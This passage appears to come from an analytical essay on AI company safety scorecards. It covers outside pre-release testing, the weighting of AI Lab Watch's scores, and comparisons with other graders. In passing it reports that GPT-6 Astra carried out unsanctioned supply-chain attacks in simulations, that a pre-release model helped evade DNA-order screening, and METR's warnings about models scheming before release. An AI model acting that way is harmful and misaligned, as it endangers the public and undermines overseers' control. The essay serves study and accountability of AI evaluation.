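| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | No figure | Helpful-only, no filters | Free to publish after release |

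The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. xAI appeared to do best on access, but neither it nor DeepMind named its evaluators, so nobody could ask them what they found. OpenAI named nine, including METR, SecureBio and both governments' institutes, which makes its answers much easier to check.

Three of the five companies met Stein-Perlman's minimum by giving evaluators access to a helpful-only model without filters. Under the later taxonomy, this is still black-box access, which Charnock and colleagues would use for minor updates. None of the five reported letting evaluators fine-tune the model.

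### Risks before release

Even five weeks of access may come too late if the company is already using the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares testing before release to crash tests for cars, which work because the danger starts when customers get the product, whereas a powerful AI model can be dangerous before release. METR warns of theft and scheming, which are the checklist's reasons for testing early, and also that employees could misuse a model in secret.

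METR still thought testing before release was necessary. It also wanted companies to forecast what their next models would be able to do and, at the very least, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It asked for better security, monitoring of internal use and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

The survey answers suggest that the objection applies in practice. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers of GPT-5 finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. xAI and Z.ai said their outside tests came before broad internal use.

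### Government agreements and the record in late 2026

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies often gave it versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified settings.

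These tests inform the government, as Stein-Perlman wanted, but they do less for public accountability because NIST didn't promise to publish the results. Companies can also decline to take part. The centre has since changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its agreements with developers as voluntary.

Outside testers have gained much more access to AI models since 2024, including OpenAI's recent ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) has sections on outside evaluations by the UK's AISI and Apollo Research. Before the model's public release, AISI also tested whether it would carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations with its hacking filters turned off (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

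AISI again had access to versions with the hacking safeguards disabled for its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a test in unusual detail. SecureBio received the model on 26 October, including a version without biological safeguards. It chose its own methods, sent its first findings after four days and delivered its final report on 13 November. The whole process took 15 weekdays, still less than the European norm.

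In one test, SecureBio asked the model for help getting round the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. An early version with the biology filters off refused only 2.1% of the requests, although earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. Ordinary users would have been protected anyway, because every version with the full safeguards refused throughout. But filters can fail, and SecureBio found the weakness in the model's own refusals in time for OpenAI to fix it before release.

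Legal requirements for outside testing are developing slowly. The European code requires companies that sign it to use independent outside evaluators, according to the Future of Life Institute. It makes exceptions if a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if the company can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Illinois passed the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Those audits begin in 2028, and because they are annual, a company could release several models between audits.

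## How the scores were calculated and how far to trust them

Stein-Perlman gave each company a single percentage for risk assessment. On AI Lab Watch, nobody reached 50%. Most of the scores stayed the same between 13 July 2025 and the site's last update on 15 September:

| Company | 13 July 2025 | 15 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% | 44% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 34% |
| Google DeepMind | 29% | 29% |
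| Meta | 1% | 6% |
| xAI | 1% | 6% |
| Microsoft | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% |

There is no recorded reason for the rise in Meta's and xAI's scores. Both companies issued safety frameworks between the two dates. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) dates Meta's version 1.1 to 14 July and xAI's framework to 20 August. The timing may be a coincidence, because the category was about testing and Stein-Perlman thought xAI's framework was dreadful.

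### The arithmetic

Each category consisted of several criteria. Stein-Perlman weighted both the criteria and the categories by how much they currently mattered for safety and how much a score would reveal about a company. Risk assessment carried 27% of the total. In September, Anthropic scored 44% in this category, which contributed about 11.9 (0.44 × 27) of its 28 points overall. OpenAI scored 34%, which contributed about 9.2 of its 18 points.

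DeepMind finished ahead of OpenAI overall, 20% to 18%, although it was behind on risk assessment. The July scores, when DeepMind led by 21% to 17%, show how this could happen:

| Category | Weight | DeepMind | OpenAI | DeepMind's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 32% | −0.81 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 8% | 2% | +1.26 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 37% | +2.66 |
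| Misuse prevention | 12% | 4% | 5% | −0.12 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | +0.60 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 13% | 32% | −1.52 |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | +1.56 |
| Total | 100% | 21% | 17% | +3.63 |

DeepMind made up for its lower risk assessment score mainly with safety research, a category that covers both what a company publishes and how much it helps outside researchers. DeepMind's overall lead over OpenAI doesn't depend much on the exact weights. If the other six categories kept their relative weights, risk assessment would have to count for about two-thirds of the total score for OpenAI to overtake DeepMind.

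Some of the weights affected the totals less than their size suggests. Scheming risk prevention counted for 21% of the overall score, but no company scored above 8% on it, so it never added more than 1.7 points to a company's total. Anthropic and OpenAI each got at least three-quarters of their points from risk assessment and safety research combined, and DeepMind got just under three-quarters.

In 2024 Stein-Perlman made a spreadsheet of the original scorecard after a reader asked for a way to try other weights. Some totals were a point higher in the spreadsheet than on the site, probably because the site rounded down.

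The 2025 home page shows only the category totals, so readers can't tell from it how Anthropic's 44% breaks down by criterion, which documents earned the company points, or how a particular test or missing report affected the total.

### Where the evidence came from

Stein-Perlman relied mostly on public documents. In April 2024 he also sent the companies questions, though he couldn't reach Microsoft. He asked Anthropic whether outside evaluators had tested Claude 3 before its release. He asked OpenAI how it could run evals before training a model, which its framework seemed to promise, and he asked Meta whether any capability would make it stop releasing its models' weights. According to *Questions for labs*, one person had replied a week later, in a personal capacity, but hadn't answered any of the questions.

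The companies' silence is weak evidence against them. One commenter thought answering such questions in writing without consulting lawyers would be a terrible idea. Stein-Perlman replied that he hadn't tried hard to get answers and wasn't trying to shame anyone, though he rather hoped answers to such basic questions already existed in writing somewhere.

Then Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic sent corrections. In its policy, Anthropic had promised tests every three months but mentioned them only "during model training and fine-tuning", so Stein-Perlman had worried that the tests stopped once a model was released. Hatfield-Dodds told him this was a drafting error and that Anthropic had always kept testing models after release. He also said Anthropic had recently formalised a way for staff to report breaches of the policy, which met the scorecard's criteria for handling safety concerns.

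Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's score from 45 to 48 but didn't say whether this was the overall score or the score for one category. The corrections were about risk assessment and reporting concerns, which would fit a category score, but they could also have changed the overall score.

Whichever score it was, the episode shows a weakness in the method. Anthropic was already doing something the scorecard asked for, but Stein-Perlman didn't learn of it until an employee wrote to him. Other companies may have had similar practices but no employee willing to write. A low score therefore means that Stein-Perlman found little public evidence of good testing, and it isn't evidence that the company didn't test.

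He accepted this limit when grading security. When a commenter on *Introducing AI Lab Watch* wrote that Google protected its systems better than OpenAI or Anthropic, he said he had the same impression but had found no objective criteria based on public information that would capture it, and he asked for suggestions.

The problem is less serious for risk assessment than for security. A company has good reasons to keep the details of its defences secret, but publishing tests is on the checklist, and an outsider can't rely on a test that nobody has described. Still, the score combines how well a company tests with how much it discloses, so a company that did excellent tests and published nothing could score about the same as one that did no testing.

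### Microsoft's 1% and the weight on rogue AI

LessWrong user Dan H criticized the original scorecard on several points. He was surprised that it gave Microsoft 1% for risk assessment. He argued that the companies had all signed the White House commitments and so were all checking for these hazards.

This is a weak argument, because signing a commitment to test isn't the same as testing. Dan H himself made much the same point elsewhere in his comment, complaining that the site gave too many points for voluntary commitments that companies could easily break. He also thought Meta was doing a good job on safety, and linked to two recent papers as evidence, including one on CyberSecEval 2. Meta was testing, but Google's researchers later showed that those tests were a poor guide to what models could do.

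Microsoft had a better defence than Dan H's. It said that it had set up a joint safety board with OpenAI in 2021, that the board used capability thresholds to decide when a model needed review before release, and that the board had reviewed GPT-4. Stein-Perlman wanted to know what the thresholds were, how Microsoft measured capabilities and whether he could see the documents. By September 2024 he thought the board was probably ineffective. The 1% score is a harsh but defensible measure of what Microsoft had shown the public, though it could greatly understate what Microsoft actually did.

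Dan H's other main objection was that the scorecard focused too much on rogue AI. He thought the risk assessment criteria gave less priority to biological catastrophe than to scheming. He found the criteria odd even for assessing rogue AI risk, because many people who worry about that risk think a model might well escape during training. He would have put half the priority on that period. He wanted a statement at the outset that the site treated loss of control as the main extreme risk.

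Stein-Perlman thanked him and called the feedback very helpful. He said he had some factual disagreements, which he might add later, but he didn't answer the objections one by one.

The objection still applies to the rebuilt site, which gave scheming risk prevention nearly twice the weight of misuse prevention (21% to 12%). But removing the scheming category from the July scores and scaling up the other weights leaves all seven companies in the same order. The totals can't show whether the 2025 risk assessment criteria themselves emphasised scheming over other risks.

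### What would 100% mean?

When Stein-Perlman announced the 2025 version, he wrote that he didn't feel great about the numbers. One reader of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* asked why, in that case, the site had so many of them. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any available substitute. He didn't know how to make them less prominent without losing what they conveyed.

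One of the site's designers defended the scores as a way of organising the material. He wrote that without a table, readers would face a huge amount of prose, and that they could use the numbers to find the places worth reading, usually where companies differed most or where scores were especially high or low.

Another reader called it silly to give a score based on guesswork, and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% meant. Neither defence answers that question. The most natural reading is that a company would get 100% if public evidence showed it fully meeting every criterion, with the more important criteria counting for more. Even that company might not be safe because, according to the home page, the criteria aren't exhaustive and some important things are hard to measure. A commenter on the 2024 launch had similarly said that a company could come first and still pose a risk that reasonable people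 would find unacceptable.

The scores also can't support fine comparisons. A company with 44% isn't twice as safe as one with 22%. One employee's corrections moved Anthropic's score by three points in 2024, and OpenAI's lead over DeepMind on risk assessment in July 2025 was also three points. Similar corrections from someone at DeepMind could easily have erased that lead. The gap between DeepMind's 29% and Meta's 1% is much harder to attribute to such errors. Stein-Perlman wrote, "I endorse the words more than the numbers", and called the scores and weights largely judgement calls.

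### Why DeepMind came first in 2024

Stein-Perlman had ranked the companies differently in *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* in September 2024. He put DeepMind first and OpenAI second, with Anthropic equal to OpenAI or slightly behind. Meta was far behind those three, and everyone else was further behind. He endorsed this ranking only weakly and said reasonable people disagreed with it.

That ranking compared the companies' tests for dangerous capabilities, as described in their own reports. He thought DeepMind covered the threats best and was the most open about its methods and results. Its hacking tests seemed reasonable to him, and he liked its tests of manipulation, which included getting a user to click on a suspicious link. He noted too little detail to judge Anthropic's biology tests and some of its hacking tests. He left thresholds and planned responses out of the comparison.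 Including them might have lowered DeepMind's standing, because it scored most of its tests from 0 to 4 without deciding in advance what score would be alarming.

The 2025 category covered more than tests for dangerous capabilities. The companies had also released new models and reports by then, so Anthropic's move from third place to first could reflect better work, a different standard or both.

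The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July and listed a trial only for Anthropic. Participants in groups of 8 to 10 had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, with or without access to a version of Claude that had its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The trial fits the category's criteria, but there is no record of how many points it earned.

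### How other graders ranked the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) graded many of the same companies in the same month. For risk assessment, it gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, DeepMind a C-, Meta a D, and xAI and DeepSeek failing grades. The top three are in the same order as on AI Lab Watch, which is some reassurance that Stein-Perlman's judgement wasn't eccentric, though both graders depended heavily on what the companies chose to publish.

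A year later the top three were level. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave all of them a C+, although it described OpenAI as the leader because of its broader tests and its work with outside testers. The institute reaches its grades quite differently from Stein-Perlman. Its staff collect evidence on six indicators:

- tests for dangerous capabilities
- elicitation
- human uplift trials
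- independent review of the company's tests
- outside testing before release
- rewards for people who report flaws

Experts from a panel of seven then grade each company from A to F. Each expert decides how much each indicator matters, and the institute averages the grades.

A panel depends less on one person's views. But the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so an outsider can't tell which indicators decided the result. With AI Lab Watch, anyone can at least redo the sum from the category scores. Axios also points out that several panel members share significant concerns about advanced AI, so the panel isn't a cross-section of opinion.

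The institute has had more success getting answers. Five of the nine companies replied to the 35-question survey it sent in April 2026. It still can't verify what companies say, so it has to assume that their official reports are true. It also admits that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice, a problem Stein-Perlman had too.

One reviewer called the companies' definition of dangerous capabilities "overly narrow" and saw no discussion of how they chose their risks. This reviewer wanted attention to deaths that were already happening, whereas Dan H had wanted more weight on biology. A scorecard for extreme risks can't fully meet the reviewer's request without changing its purpose.

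Mistral, which got a failing grade, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. Stein-Perlman faced a similar objection in 2024 to his criteria for releasing models. He agreed that the criteria were flawed in this respect, but didn't think fixing them would change any company's score. The objection has some force when a grader asks about filters, which anyone running an open model can remove, but much less when the grader asks about testing. A company that publishes its weights can't take them back, so it has more reason than others to test first.

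SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, graded companies' written safety frameworks instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks, without considering system cards or published research, against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It also defines what the percentages mean. A company gets 10% on a criterion if its framework barely mentions the subject, 50% if it covers the subject moderately well with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard.

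The table sets their overall scores beside the two sets of risk assessment grades:

| Company | AI Lab Watch: risk assessment, September 2025 | Future of Life Institute: risk assessment, summer 2026 | Stelling and colleagues: written framework, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% | C+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | 34% | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 29% | C+ | 20% |
| Meta | 6% | D+ | 21% |
| xAI | 6% | D- | 16% |
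| Microsoft | 1% | Not graded | 18% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | F | No framework |

The most striking case is Meta, which scored slightly higher than DeepMind on its written framework but far lower on both risk assessment scores. Stelling and colleagues noted that their result differed from AI Lab Watch's overall scores (20% for DeepMind and 5% for Meta) and attributed the difference to what they had chosen to measure. Meta's framework describes specific ways a catastrophe could happen and includes more detailed promises about monitoring models after release. DeepMind's lost points for relying more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

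A framework score can make a company look better than it is, because companies don't always do what they promise. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which had committed to sharing its test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. They also checked only whether a framework describes a process, so a company could score well with thresholds that are far too high. Stein-Perlman's category measures more directly whether a company has found out what its models can do, though its numbers are rougher. The two scores can differ widely. Microsoft's framework got the median score of the twelve, but AI Lab Watch gave the company 1% for risk assessment.
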